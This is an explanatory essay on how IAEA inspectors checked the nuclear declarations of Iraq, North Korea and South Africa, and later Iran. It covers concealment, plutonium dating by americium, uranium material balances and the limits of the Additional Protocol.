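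The programme, code-named Petrochemical Project 3, cost more than three billion dollars. Its largest task was to enrich uranium, which means raising the share of uranium-235 until the material is usable in a bomb. The scientists tried several methods but preferred electromagnetic separation, in which magnets bend a beam of uranium ions and the lighter uranium-235 curves more sharply than the rest. Iraq was building two plants for this, at Tarmiya and Sharqat, and a weapons factory at Al Atheer. Dillon and Baute calculate in *An Overview of the IAEA Action Team Activities in Iraq* that the two enrichment plants would together have made about 20 kg of high-enriched uranium a year, enough for one bomb.

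Iraq also hid nearly 400 tonnes of natural uranium. Some came from Brazil, Niger and Portugal, and some from a fertiliser plant that processed uranium-bearing phosphate. The scientists even irradiated nuclear material in one of the inspected reactors and separated five or six grams of plutonium, less than a thousandth of the IAEA's significant quantity.

The inspectors were checking declared material, which was where it should have been. When they returned after the Gulf War of 1991, they found the high-enriched reactor fuel intact. Dillon and Baute, who led the agency's Iraq team in turn, accept that safeguards had failed seriously, but they blame the rules rather than the inspectors. The intact fuel supports this view, though it is also a convenient one for two agency officials. They add that press reports in the late 1980s should have raised suspicions, and that national intelligence services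 presumably knew more and kept it to themselves. But Coe and Vaynman note that Iraq had also hidden the extent and progress of its programme from the United States.

### The declarations of 1991

After a US-led coalition drove Iraq out of Kuwait, the UN Security Council set ceasefire terms in Resolution 687, in April 1991. Iraq had 15 days to declare everything it had for making nuclear weapons, and it had to admit inspectors and give all of it up. A new body, the United Nations Special Commission (UNSCOM), was responsible for inspection and disarmament of Iraq's chemical and biological weapons and long-range missiles. An article in The Foreign Service Journal (2010) calls this coercive disarmament rather than an arms-control accord, so lessons from the case may not apply to agreements that states enter by choice.

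Iraq changed its account several times as evidence came out.

| Date | What Iraq declared | What it left out |
|---|---|---|
| 18 April 1991 | That it had no weapons-usable material | Even the reactor fuel that the IAEA had been inspecting |
| 27 April 1991 | The known fuel, 23 buildings at Tuwaitha and a uranium plant | Every enrichment and weapons site outside Tuwaitha |
| 7 July 1991 | Enrichment work, hidden uranium and plutonium separation | Any intention to build weapons |
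| October 1991 | Research on weapons | How far that research had gone, and the main centrifuge site |
| August 1995 | A crash programme to build one bomb, the centrifuge site and many documents | Some details of weapons design and foreign help |

When the first inspectors arrived in May, Iraqi staff readily showed them the farmland where staff had buried reactor fuel during the bombing. Elsewhere at Tuwaitha, the suspect buildings were empty. Someone appeared to have wrecked some of them further after the air raids and scattered debris to hide traces of earlier work. At Tarmiya, which Iraq described as a transformer factory, the team noticed that the electricity supply was much too large for one.

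Inspectors had expected to find centrifuges, which enrich uranium by spinning it as a gas. But just after they left, reconnaissance photographs showed Iraqis digging up disc-shaped objects near Tuwaitha. Veterans of the American wartime bomb project studied the inspectors' pictures of Tarmiya. The discs turned out to be magnets for electromagnetic separation, an enrichment method the American project had used before abandoning it for another.

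In late June a second team, led by David Kay, went to a military camp that was hiding the equipment. Iraq kept the inspectors out for three days, and by then the equipment had gone. Three days after that, the inspectors located it again and arrived unannounced at another camp. While officers argued with the team at the gate, two inspectors climbed a water tower and saw a convoy leaving by a back exit. Two others drove to intercept it and photographed nearly a hundred heavy vehicles, many with their loads uncovered. Iraqi personnel fired warning shots, according to *IAEA and Iraqi Nuclear Weapons*, a compilation of agency findings by the Federation of American Scientists. On 7 July Iraq admitted to the enrichment work but still called its programme peaceful.

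In September inspectors acting on intelligence searched two buildings in central Baghdad and found the programme's records. Iraqi officials seized the papers for about six hours and removed some of them. The next day, when the team refused to hand over what it had collected, they trapped it in a car park for four days. Some inspectors had hidden documents on them, including a progress report that identified Al Atheer as the place where Iraq would develop and produce nuclear weapons.

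Accounts differ on when Iraq conceded this. Thorne dates the admission to 21 October 1991. Dillon and Baute recall Iraqi officials insisting that Al Atheer was used only to study what a weapon would require, in case the leadership ever wanted one. Baute writes in *Timeline Iraq* (2004) that Iraq denied the site's real purpose until the summer of 1995.

### Hussein Kamel's defection

Lieutenant-General Hussein Kamel, Saddam Hussein's son-in-law, had supervised all of Iraq's work on nuclear, biological and chemical weapons. When he left for Jordan in August 1995, the Iraqi government hurried to disclose information before he could. It invited the inspectors back, claimed that Kamel had kept information from the country's leaders, and produced a large store of documents that he had supposedly hidden at his chicken farm. Dillon and Baute thought this story unlikely, but the IAEA did not challenge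 it because it wanted Iraq to keep providing information. When inspectors met Kamel in Amman, he added little about the nuclear programme.

Iraq now admitted that after invading Kuwait it had begun a crash programme to make a bomb from its research-reactor fuel. Inspectors checked this fuel twice a year, and a fully prepared state could have turned it into bomb components between two visits. Iraq was not that well prepared, and inspectors had found the fuel intact in 1991. But the plan showed that a state could use undeclared buildings to prepare to misuse material it had declared correctly.

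The IAEA rejected Iraq's 74-page "full, final and complete" declaration. After two years of discussions, Iraq produced a new one of more than 2,000 pages, including appendices.

### An absence that Iraq could not prove

By early 1994 the IAEA had removed the last of Iraq's known weapons-usable material and destroyed the buildings and equipment it had linked to the weapons programme. In October 1997 it reported no indications that Iraq had kept any practical ability to make nuclear weapons. But the agency also warned, in a passage that FAS reproduces, that finding no indication of something does not prove that it does not exist. It thought it prudent to assume that Iraq had kept documents and samples of important components. In 1998 the IAEA added that some uncertainty was inevitable in any countrywide search for things that are easy to hide or disguise.

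Iraq had added to this uncertainty in the summer of 1991, when it destroyed equipment and documents on its own. Baute calls this its most damaging act of concealment. Inspectors had no record of their own of what was destroyed, only Iraq's word and whatever remains they could find. The IAEA later had to dig in the desert to recover and count what Iraq had hidden. Iraqi officials thought the agency was making too much of small gaps. In *Iraq's fulfillment of UNSCR 687 (1991)* (1997), they complained that an IAEA report had left out several answers they had recently sent on what they called minor subjects.

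A simple calculation shows why a record of concealment makes it harder to prove an absence. Suppose that an outside government believes, with probability p, that a state has a hidden programme, and that inspectors would find such a programme with probability d. If they find nothing, the government should lower its belief to

p(1 − d) / [p(1 − d) + (1 − p)]

In an invented example, the government is initially 60 per cent sure that there is a programme. If it expects inspectors to find an existing programme nine times in ten, an inspection that finds nothing reduces its belief to 13 per cent. If it thinks the state hides things so well that inspectors would succeed only three times in ten, the same result reduces its belief only to 51 per cent. A late confession like that of 1995 can raise p, because it shows that the state lied before, and lower d, because it shows that earlier inspections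 missed something.

The inspectors left in December 1998, just before American and British air strikes, and did not return for almost four years. In the meantime the IAEA studied satellite images, but these could not show whether nuclear work was going on inside a building. Baute recalls that governments took speculation and worst-case readings of uncertain intelligence at face value, and that by 2002 many of the officials who knew the subject had moved to other jobs.

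### The declaration of December 2002

In November 2002 the Security Council adopted Resolution 1441, which required Iraq to submit another complete declaration. Iraq delivered a long one on 7 December, in which it maintained that all substantive work on its nuclear programme had ended in April 1991 (quoted in the IAEA's preliminary assessment, 2002). The agency found the declaration consistent with what it already knew about the pre-1991 programme. But according to the IAEA's *Fifteenth Consolidated Report of the Director General* (2003), the declaration added nothing significant on the questions open since 1998, which concerned weapons design, centrifuges and foreign help.

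The declaration might have looked much the same whether or not Iraq had more to declare, and Iraq had previously presented several incomplete accounts as complete. The IAEA had already objected to the claim that Iraq abandoned the programme in April 1991, because Iraq had kept hiding documents and equipment until at least August 1995. American intelligence agencies mostly presumed that Iraq was still pursuing banned weapons. The lack of direct evidence did not surprise them, because they knew Iraq was good at concealment.

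Iraq was much more open to the new inspections. Between November 2002 and March 2003 the IAEA carried out 237 inspections at about 148 locations, most of them unannounced. Iraq gave inspectors immediate access to every place they asked to see, including presidential compounds and private homes. They found that Iraq's industry was decaying and that less than a third of the old centrifuge staff remained at the company that had succeeded their group. They found no evidence that Iraq wanted its imported aluminium tubes for anything but rockets, and they concluded that documents about a uranium purchase from Niger were forged.

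Access to people was less complete. The agency interviewed 17 Iraqis at places it chose, but only two agreed to speak alone and without a tape recorder. In a former scientist's home, inspectors also found many papers about a pre-1991 laser enrichment programme. By 17 March 2003 the IAEA had found no evidence of a revived nuclear programme, but it had not had time to complete its review. The invasion began a few days later.

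In 2004, the Iraq Survey Group, the American-led team that then searched the country, reported that Iraq had no weapons of mass destruction and had suspended its programmes by 1996, but planned to resume them once sanctions ended. Kay, who had led the June 1991 inspection and later the Survey Group, said of the prewar estimates, "We were all wrong," though the IAEA had been right about the nuclear programme.

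### Why Iraq obstructed inspectors

In 1991 Iraq obstructed inspectors because it was hiding a weapons programme. That motive does not explain why it kept resisting in the later 1990s, after it had suspended its programmes.

Coe and Vaynman, drawing on research by Gregory Koblentz (2018), argue that Saddam feared for his safety. The United States was supporting attempts to overthrow him, and the CIA had penetrated inspection teams and reportedly used their visits to contact plotters. His palaces were large enough to hide weapons work, but inspectors who entered them could also learn how his guards protected him. The Special Security Office both hid the weapons programmes and protected Saddam, so the officials who knew most about past concealment also knew how to reach him. In captured recordings, Saddam and his advisers discuss whether giving in to inspectors would endanger the regime. Nearly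 all the visits Iraq obstructed involved these sensitive sites.

Coe and Vaynman treat this as a severe case of the transparency–security trade-off. They believe that without the trade-off Iraq would have accepted even the most intrusive inspections, and that there would have been no war. The events of 2002 and 2003 give some reason to doubt this, since Iraq opened the presidential compounds and the invasion followed anyway. Coe and Vaynman could reply that they mean permanent inspections, whereas Iraq opened the compounds for less than four months and only under threat of invasion. The Survey Group's finding that Iraq meant to resume its programmes would support this reply, because a brief inspection could not have settled what Iraq would do later.

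Investigators after the war thought that Saddam had wanted to deter Iran, Iraq's enemy in the 1980s war, by leaving it unsure whether he still had dangerous weapons. This would explain why he was willing to look guilty, but it fits less well with where Iraq obstructed inspectors. Blocking visits to factories and laboratories would also have kept Iran guessing, yet Iraq mainly blocked visits to places connected with Saddam's security. It also kept telling the Security Council that it had no such weapons. Saddam may not have set out to create Iran's doubts but still welcomed them.

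In *Cheater's Dilemma*, Braut-Hegghammer (2020) puts more weight on what Iraq had done before. Its leaders had to decide how much to reveal when further revelations made the lifting of sanctions unlikely and continued denial prevented it, and they had trouble controlling their own subordinates. In a talk based on new primary sources, Braut-Hegghammer describes disagreements inside the Iraqi state over what to disclose and what to deny. A government in that position may be unable to give a full account even if it decides to. The laser papers found in the scientist's home could be an example, although the find does not show whether anyone in the leadership knew about them.

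The cheater's dilemma explains more of the period than the other two accounts, because it covers both the partial confessions of the early 1990s and the unconvincing declaration of 2002. But confession did improve Iraq's standing with the IAEA. According to Baute, Iraq was more open after August 1995 than ever before, which helped the agency reach a coherent picture of the nuclear programme by 1997. The governments that controlled the sanctions did not reward Iraq for this openness.

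In the chapter *Sanctions with Inspectors* of *The Art of Coercion*, Pauly (2025) argues that the main obstacle to full transparency was Washington's difficulty in convincing Baghdad that sanctions could ever end. If the United States would punish Iraq whatever it did, Iraq had little reason to risk disclosure. This argument is compatible with Saddam's fear of inspections, since he had reason to think the United States wanted him gone whether or not he disarmed.

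### The Additional Protocol

The IAEA drew up the Additional Protocol of 1997 in response to Iraq's hidden programme. A state that accepts it must describe every building on its nuclear sites, including those that contain no nuclear material. The state must also report nuclear research that uses no nuclear material, factories that make enrichment equipment, and exports of specialised equipment. Inspectors can visit any part of a nuclear site with 24 hours' notice, or two hours' if they are already there for another inspection. They can also ask to take environmental samples at places the state has not declared.

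Baute believes that inspectors with these powers would have prevented Iraq from doing most of its secret work in the undeclared buildings at Tuwaitha. The Protocol would also have required Iraq to report its uranium mining and its manufacture of electromagnetic separators, so omitting either would have been a violation that other evidence could expose. It would have helped less with Al Atheer, a weapons site away from any declared nuclear facility, because inspectors would first have needed a reason to go there.

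The Protocol binds only states that accept it. In 2001 Dillon and Baute complained that governments were slow to do so, and dozens still had not brought it into force by 2024. A state that has accepted it can stop applying it, as Iran did. A state may also manage inspectors' access to protect commercial secrets and sensitive information, which makes the Protocol easier to accept but limits what inspectors can see.

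The Additional Protocol gives inspectors much weaker powers than the IAEA had in Iraq under Resolution 687. For example, it gives them no right to question scientists in private or to search a home for documents. Dillon and Baute describe the powers in Iraq as far beyond anything a state would concede voluntarily. Even with those powers, the agency could report only that it had found no indications of a remaining weapons capability. Dillon and Baute also warned that its monitoring would face a serious challenge if Iraq obtained weapons-usable material from abroad, because Iraq would then not need the large plants that inspectors were best at finding.

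## North Korea and South Africa: two opening declarations checked

South Africa gave the IAEA its first inventory of nuclear material in late 1991, and North Korea did so in May 1992. Both had run secret nuclear programmes for years, and the agency had just learned from Iraq how much a declaration could leave out. Its inspectors therefore wanted to know what each state had produced as well as what it still held. They eventually accepted South Africa's account, but by July 1992 they had begun to find problems with North Korea's.

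### North Korea's 90 grams

North Korea joined the NPT in December 1985 but took more than six years to bring the required safeguards agreement into force. Its initial report, dated 4 May 1992, covered the nuclear complex at Yongbyon, about 100 km north of Pyongyang. The complex had a small reactor and a nearly finished "Radiochemical Laboratory", which was in fact a reprocessing plant for extracting plutonium from used reactor fuel. North Korea said it had run the plant once, in 1990, on a few damaged fuel rods, and had obtained about 90 grams of plutonium. *North Korean Plutonium Production* (Albright, 1994) gives the figure as about 100 grams. Either amount is little more than one per cent of the IAEA's significant quantity.

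North Korean officials also acknowledged separating a few grams in the mid-1970s, using fuel from a Soviet-supplied research reactor. Hans Blix, the IAEA's director general, visited in May 1992 and asked whether they had run a pilot plant after that experiment. They replied that they had gone straight from the experiment to the large building, according to Blix's briefing to the UN Security Council (IAEA 1993).

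At first the North Koreans were open. Their foreign minister told a visiting American delegation, "The IAEA will be able to see anything it likes," and said this could include places missing from the initial inventory (Los Angeles Times, 1992). When inspectors asked for samples of the most radioactive waste, technicians at the plant improvised a way to reach it. North Korean officials later told the agency that some of the technicians had received excessive doses of radiation doing so.

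### Dating plutonium by its americium

Inspectors wiped the insides of the glove boxes, the sealed cabinets where workers handle freshly purified plutonium. Laboratories in Austria, elsewhere in Europe and in the United States then analysed the traces.

Reactor plutonium is a mixture of isotopes, and one of them, plutonium-241, decays into americium-241 with a half-life of about 14.3 years. Reprocessing removes the americium along with other impurities. Afterwards it builds up again at a known rate, so the amount in a sample shows how long ago someone purified the plutonium. If R is the number of americium-241 atoms for each remaining atom of plutonium-241, and t is the time since separation in years, then

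R = 2^(t/14.3) − 1

Americium-241 itself decays so slowly (its half-life is over 400 years) that the formula can ignore this.

| Years since separation | Americium-241 as a share of remaining plutonium-241 | Date of separation for a sample measured in mid-1992 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | mid-1991 |
| 2 | 10% | mid-1990 |
| 3 | 16% | mid-1989 |

If North Korea had run the plant only in the spring of 1990, every sample should have had a ratio of roughly 10 per cent. According to Albright, the analyses instead pointed to separate operations in 1989, 1990 and 1991.

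Americium dating can give the wrong year. If the chemistry leaves some americium behind, the sample looks older than it is, which might explain a date of 1989 but not one of 1991. Purifying the 1990 plutonium again in 1991 would have produced the later date without adding any plutonium. The IAEA found evidence against this in the proportions of plutonium isotopes, which chemical processing does not change. The share of plutonium-240 grows the longer fuel stays in a reactor. This share was different in the separated plutonium than in the waste and the glove boxes, so they could not all have come from the same fuel. The agency also calculated that the fuel had been irradiated for longer than North Korea claimed, which implied more plutonium.

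Blix compared the declared plutonium and the declared waste to two gloves that do not match. There had to be other waste that matched the plutonium and other plutonium that matched the waste, and inspectors had seen neither. But he could not say whether grams or kilograms were missing. Isotope ratios are the same in a speck of plutonium as in a large piece, so they can show that undeclared material exists but not how much.

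The inspectors considered two explanations. North Korea might have reprocessed more fuel from the research reactor than it admitted, which would have added a few tens of grams at most. Or it might have taken much more fuel out of the Yongbyon reactor, which could have yielded several kilograms. North Korea denied both and said that waste from the 1970s experiment had mixed with the newer waste, and that the agency had misjudged how evenly the reactor irradiated its fuel. Some American and IAEA officials thought this could account for a few of the discrepancies, but not for the measurements from the glove boxes. North Korea supplied few of the operating records that might have settled the matter.

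### The buried storey

The waste from separating plutonium is much harder to hide than the plutonium itself, a few kilograms of which take up no more space than a fist. Blix told the Security Council that each kilogram of separated plutonium leaves about 200 cubic metres of waste. At that rate, 90 grams would leave about 18 cubic metres and 10 kg about 2,000. By finding the waste, inspectors could have learned whether North Korea had understated its plutonium by a little or a lot.

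American satellite photographs showed two places where North Korea might have stored undeclared reprocessing waste. One was a building 50 metres long, close to the reprocessing plant. Early pictures showed two storeys, and trenches running to the plant that suggested buried pipes. In later pictures, earth covered the lower storey. Two IAEA officials had visited this building in September 1992, before the agency had the pictures. They saw a single storey containing some military equipment and had no instruments for finding a basement.

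The other was an outdoor site with a pattern of round and square holes, typical of waste stores at research reactors supplied by the Soviet Union. It looked much like one that inspectors knew at Tuwaitha in Iraq. North Korea had covered its site with earth, removed the road and planted trees. A US official told Albright that the camouflage went up shortly before inspections began, but Blix dated the covering of the outdoor site to the autumn of 1992, after several inspections.

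The IAEA asked to go back to the building and take samples from both sites. North Korea withdrew its earlier offer of access anywhere. The IAEA's *Report by the Director General of the International Atomic Energy Agency* (1993) records that North Korea called both sites military and non-nuclear, and complained that the agency was relying on information from a third party. The agency replied that its own samples had first raised the doubts, so it could not ignore evidence of where they might be resolved.

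North Korea's objection had some basis. It was still formally at war with South Korea and the United States, and the photographs came from the country it feared most. Allowing the visits would also have set a precedent for inspecting its military sites based on foreign intelligence. Coe and Vaynman would call this a transparency–security trade-off. However, the agency wanted only to learn the purpose of the space beneath one floor and to sample two sites inside a nuclear complex, and it offered to discuss ways to protect military secrets. North Korea had already let agency officials into the military building and refused only when they asked about the basement.

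On 9 February 1993 Blix requested a special inspection, which a safeguards agreement allows when the agency finds a state's information inadequate. The IAEA had never requested one for an undeclared site. Its Board backed the request on 25 February, after seeing the satellite pictures in a closed session. On 12 March North Korea announced that it would leave the NPT, citing American nuclear threats and the agency's alleged bias. The Board found North Korea in non-compliance on 1 April, eleven months after the initial report.

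Withdrawal from the NPT takes three months. According to WISE International, an anti-nuclear organisation, North Korea suspended its withdrawal on 11 June, one day before it would have taken effect, and then claimed to be neither fully in the treaty nor fully out.

### The reactor fuel and the Agreed Framework

The fuel inside the reactor could also have revealed how much plutonium North Korea had made. North Korea said that almost all of it had been there since the reactor started in 1986. If so, the rods would show eight years of irradiation, but if operators had secretly replaced the core in about 1989, the newer rods would show much less. Irradiation varies across a core, so inspectors needed a few hundred rods from known positions.

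In May 1994 North Korea began to unload the reactor without letting the IAEA choose any rods. North Korea had said the work would take two months, but a new machine and round-the-clock shifts made it much faster. It offered to let inspectors take samples once the rods were in the storage pond, but the inspectors declined because nobody would then know where in the core each rod had been. On 2 June Blix told the Security Council that the agency's ability to check for past diversion had been "seriously eroded".

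The United States prepared to seek sanctions, but the two governments returned to negotiations after former president Jimmy Carter went to Pyongyang. Under the Agreed Framework of October 1994, North Korea froze its reactor and reprocessing plant under IAEA monitoring and stopped building two larger reactors. In return, an international consortium was to build two modern power reactors for North Korea. North Korea did not have to satisfy the agency about its 1992 declaration until much of that construction was complete.

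The United States accepted uncertainty about North Korea's past plutonium production in exchange for limits on future production. Albright estimated that North Korea might already have 6 to 13 kg of undeclared plutonium, enough for one or perhaps two weapons, while the unloaded fuel held about 25 kg more. The two unfinished reactors would have increased production capacity more than tenfold. He warned that estimates of the undeclared plutonium might be too high, because no analyst wanted to be the one who underestimated it. A decade later, the Nautilus Institute's *The North Korean Plutonium Stock Mid 2005* (2005) put the reasonable upper limit at about 10 kg.

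The bargain made the inspectors' work harder, because they needed old records and undisturbed waste. In a statement reproduced in a UN Security Council document (1994), North Korea argued that inspections now served only to confirm that it had diverted nothing since February 1993. Two years later, according to another Security Council document (1996), Blix reported no progress on preserving the information needed to check the first declaration.

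The Agreed Framework collapsed in 2002, after the United States accused North Korea of secretly enriching uranium. North Korea expelled the inspectors, left the NPT the following January and reprocessed the stored fuel. It tested its first nuclear weapon in 2006.

### The declaration of 2008 and the plant of 2010

North Korea made a second declaration in June 2008, during talks with the United States, South Korea, China, Japan and Russia. It declared about 31 kg of plutonium, according to press reports. The declaration did not cover its nuclear weapons or any uranium enrichment.

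The plutonium figure was plausible. In *A Return Trip to North Korea's Yongbyon Nuclear Complex*, Hecker (2010) estimated the stock at 24 to 42 kg, enough for four to eight simple weapons. With a range that wide, a state could declare 31 kg and still hide enough for a weapon or two. The enrichment programme, which the declaration left out, turned out to matter more.

Siegfried Hecker, a former director of the Los Alamos weapons laboratory, had made six earlier trips to North Korea, and each time officials had denied enriching uranium. On 12 November 2010, they took him and two Stanford University colleagues to an upper-floor window overlooking a hall of centrifuges. Hecker had expected to see a few dozen, but the chief engineer said there were 2,000, with a capacity of 8,000 kg SWU a year. A separative work unit (SWU) measures the effort of separating uranium isotopes. Hecker calculated that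 the plant could make up to 2 tonnes of low-enriched reactor fuel a year, or up to 40 kg of high-enriched uranium if its operators rearranged it.

The building looked new, but Hecker later identified it as the reactor fuel rod factory he had visited in February 2008 to confirm that North Korea had disabled it. The engineer said work on the new plant had begun in April 2009, the month North Korea again expelled inspectors. Satellites had photographed Yongbyon for years, and their images showed the waste building under construction but not the centrifuge plant, which was inside an existing factory.

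North Korea began building this plant after its 2008 declaration, so the declaration had not omitted it. But it is hard to believe that a country could go from nothing to 2,000 centrifuges in nineteen months. Hecker thought the enrichment effort had started in the 1970s or 1980s and accelerated in the 1990s through dealings with the Pakistani engineer A. Q. Khan. He could not confirm that the plant was running, and he worried more about a similar one elsewhere, set up to make bomb material.

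North Korea might have kept this secret for longer, and its reasons for showing the plant are unclear. Arms Control Wonk's *North Korea’s Mixed Messages* (2010) argues from the plant's location at Yongbyon, near a new three-storey guest house, that North Korea meant to exhibit it to show foreigners that sanctions were failing. The Arms Control Association's *N. Korea Reveals Uranium-Enrichment Plant* (2010) describes a less orderly process. Jack Pritchard, a former American envoy, had heard about the plant at Yongbyon earlier that month and seems to have urged officials to show it to Hecker. Foreign ministry staff were surprised that anyone had told him. Hecker's guides said they had not wanted to show him the plant but had orders to. Whatever the motive, North Korea decided what the visitors saw and hurried them past the control-room screens.

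### What the IAEA can see in 2026

The IAEA has had no inspectors in North Korea since 2009, so it relies on satellite images and published material, including photographs that North Korea releases. In June 2026 state media showed Kim Jong Un touring an enrichment plant. The agency compared those photographs with satellite images of a building under construction and, in a report dated 28 August, identified the building as a second enrichment plant at Yongbyon, with room for up to 28 cascades, or linked groups of centrifuges. The plant that Hecker visited had six. The agency also found signs that a new annex at Kangson, near Pyongyang, had begun operating in January, according to The Straits Times' *North Korea builds new Yongbyon uranium enrichment facility, IAEA says*.

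In November Rafael Grossi, the agency's current director general, told the Board that North Korea had also extended the original Yongbyon plant. The work began in mid-September and the exterior was complete by late October, The Korea Times reported in *N. Korea external works on enrichment facility extension complete* (2026). Grossi also said the old plutonium reactor was probably still running.

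VERTIC, a British organisation that studies verification, estimates that North Korea's total enrichment capacity is about 90,900 kg SWU a year, more than eleven times what Hecker's guide claimed in 2010. The International Panel on Fissile Materials' *New enrichment facility in North Korea* (2026) reports that VERTIC thinks this could yield about 375 kg of weapon-grade uranium a year, or about thirteen significant quantities. No inspector has been able to test the assumptions behind these estimates. Even the number of plants is uncertain. The Straits Times' *North Korea is expanding its original uranium enrichment facility* (2026) reports that South Korea's unification minister said in 2025 that there were four.

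The 1992 discrepancy has never been resolved, but it has become less important as North Korea's stock has grown. The country now has a large enrichment industry and several dozen kilograms of plutonium, much more than the 10 kg that inspectors once feared they had missed.

### South Africa's silence

South Africa completed six bombs, using high-enriched uranium it made in a pilot plant near Pretoria. After F. W. de Klerk became president in 1989, his government ended the programme, closed the plant, took the weapons apart and melted the uranium down. South Africa then joined the NPT on 10 July 1991 and signed its safeguards agreement on 16 September.

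South Africa did not mention weapons in its initial report, and it did not have to. A safeguards agreement covers the nuclear material that a state has when the agreement takes effect. South Africa had to state the amount and location of its high-enriched uranium, but not that some of it had once been in bombs, so its report could omit the bombs and still be correct and complete.

South Africa's silence about the uranium's purpose still made the inspectors' work harder. The amount was consistent with a weapons programme, which many governments had long suspected. Without an explanation, they could reasonably wonder whether South Africa had declared all its uranium. Four days after South Africa signed its agreement, the IAEA's member states asked the agency to verify that the inventory was complete.

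On 24 March 1993, twelve days after North Korea announced its withdrawal from the NPT, de Klerk told parliament about South Africa's nuclear weapons programme. Pabian's *South Africa's Nuclear Weapon Program* (1995) calls de Klerk's announcement surprising. South Africa invited the IAEA to visit every site connected with the programme, according to *Verifying Nuclear Disarmament* (2023).

### Reconstructing past production

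An IAEA team of senior safeguards officials had been working in South Africa since November 1991. *Nuclear verification in South Africa* (von Baeckmann, Dillon and Perricos, 1995), written by three agency officials, describes how the team compared operating and accounting records from the period and measured the remaining nuclear material. The team needed South Africa's help to enter closed plants and consult their old records. After de Klerk's speech, the agency added nuclear-weapons specialists and began to examine the weapons programme too.

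The records matter because an enrichment plant neither creates nor destroys uranium-235. All of it that enters in the feed must leave in either the enriched product or the depleted waste, known as tails. If F is the amount of feed, and x_F, x_P and x_T are the shares of uranium-235 in the feed, product and tails, the plant must have made an amount of product

P = F(x_F − x_T) / (x_P − x_T)

Suppose, as an invented example, that a plant's records show 100 tonnes of natural uranium going in, with 0.711 per cent uranium-235. The product was 90 per cent uranium-235, and the records put the tails at an average of 0.425 per cent. The plant should then have made about 319 kg of product, so a state declaration of 319 kg would match the records.

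If the tails really averaged 0.400 per cent, the plant would have made about 347 kg, and the extra 28 kg would contain 25 kg of uranium-235, one significant quantity. An error of 0.025 percentage points in old measurements could therefore hide enough material for a bomb. A real plant is more complicated, because it makes uranium at several levels of enrichment and some material sticks in its pipes. Inspectors can narrow the uncertainty by measuring the tails still in storage and checking whether the plant ran on the days recorded in its logs, but some will remain because some of the original measurements were imprecise and nobody can repeat them.

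In September 1993 the agency reported that it had found nothing to suggest South Africa's inventory was incomplete or that any of the weapons programme survived. The agency could base this finding on records and buildings it had examined itself, though the finding did not prove either point.

*South Africa* (2023), a summary in a non-proliferation archive, reports that the country said it had destroyed its weapons components, drawings and computer software. But it kept records of how much uranium it had enriched, so inspectors could account for the uranium without the drawings. Iraq's destruction of evidence did more damage because it left no such records.

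Accounts also disagree on points that do not affect the inventory. Von Baeckmann and his co-authors mention seven devices where most sources count six, probably because South Africa had not finished the seventh. The James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *South Africa’s Nuclear Weapons Program* cites an American intelligence report that puts the start of the weapons programme in 1973, while de Klerk dated the decision to 1974.

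### Openness in a state that keeps its programme

South Africa opened its plants and records and North Korea did not, but equal openness would not necessarily have brought North Korea the same result. South Africa had already dismantled its weapons, so a full account caused it some embarrassment and little other harm. If North Korea had several kilograms of hidden plutonium, a full account would have exposed a violation and put the plutonium under inspection. South Africa decided to disarm first, and that decision explains both its openness and the clean result, although Iraq's case shows that disarming does not guarantee either.

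North Korea's refusal to open the waste building does not prove that it had kilograms of plutonium to hide. Even if it had separated only a few extra grams, it may have preferred to leave its enemies guessing, especially once the CIA had concluded that it might have enough for one or two bombs. In that case, opening the building would have shown that it was weaker than they feared.

States that intend to keep weapons sometimes declare them in detail. The United States and the Soviet Union did so with their missiles, but their treaties allowed them to keep the weapons they listed. North Korea made a partial declaration in 2008, which covered plutonium it was prepared to bargain over but left out its weapons and uranium enrichment. It did not give a complete account of a programme that it was forbidden to have and meant to continue, and neither did Iraq or South Africa.

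An agreement that let North Korea keep some of its capability might therefore get a fuller declaration than one that required it to give up everything. Laura Rockwood, who helped negotiate the 1992 safeguards agreement, told NK News that North Korea is unlikely to invite inspectors back on its own initiative but might accept them as part of a package deal. Such a deal would be hard to reconcile with the NPT, which recognises only five nuclear-weapon states. Outlook India's *IAEA Warns Of North Korea Nuclear Expansion; Kim Rejects Denuclearisation* reported that in September 2026 the IAEA's member states voted 103 to 6, with 14 abstentions, to call on North Korea to stop its nuclear activities. Kim Yo Jong, the leader's sister, replied that the country's nuclear status was "absolute".

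## Iran: undeclared sites and an unfinished account

Iran has belonged to the NPT since 1970 and, unlike North Korea, has never left it. Inspectors have visited its declared plants for decades, so the dispute has mostly been over whether its declarations are complete. Iran did not tell the IAEA about two enrichment plants until late in their construction or after others had exposed them. The agency has also concluded that Iran ran an undeclared nuclear programme until the early 2000s, which Iran denies. Since June 2025, when Israel and the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites, the agency has been unable to check most of the uranium Iran declared.

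### Natanz, Fordow and the duty to report

In August 2002 an exiled opposition group revealed that Iran was building a large enrichment plant at Natanz. Iran could argue that it had broken no rule by not reporting the plant. Its arrangements with the IAEA still used an older rule, which required a report only 180 days before nuclear material arrived at a new facility, and no material had yet arrived at Natanz. In 2003 Iran accepted a stricter rule, modified Code 3.1, which required it to report a new facility as soon as it decided to build one.

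Iran could not use the older text to defend its failure to declare nuclear material. In 2003 it admitted that the Jaber Ibn Hayan laboratory in Tehran had made uranium metal in undeclared experiments between 1995 and 2000. The IAEA Board found Iran in non-compliance in 2005 and reported it to the Security Council in 2006.

Iran told the agency about Fordow, an enrichment plant inside a mountain near Qom, in September 2009, days before the American, British and French leaders announced that they knew of it. Inspectors visited in October and found construction well advanced, according to the agency's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025). Iran said that it had returned to the older reporting rule in March 2007 and had decided later that year to build the plant. The agency replied that a state cannot change these arrangements without the agency's consent. Other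 governments told the agency that design work had begun in 2006, when Iran still accepted the stricter rule.

In February 2021 Iran again stopped applying modified Code 3.1, which it now describes as a voluntary measure tied to the 2015 nuclear deal. The IAEA answers that Iran accepted the code twelve years before that deal, and that Iran is the only state with significant nuclear activities and a comprehensive safeguards agreement that does not apply it.

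### The file that closed in 2015

In July 2015 Iran agreed with the United States, Britain, France, Germany, Russia and China to limit its enrichment and accept closer inspection in return for relief from sanctions. The IAEA was still investigating whether Iran had worked on a bomb. It agreed with Iran on a timetable for finishing the inquiry and issued a final assessment in December.

The agency concluded that Iran had made a coordinated effort relevant to developing a nuclear explosive before the end of 2003, and that some of the work had continued afterwards. It judged that the work had not gone beyond feasibility and scientific studies and acquiring certain skills. It had no credible indications of such work after 2009. On 15 December the Board noted the assessment and closed its consideration of the matter, although Iran had not admitted to any weapons work.

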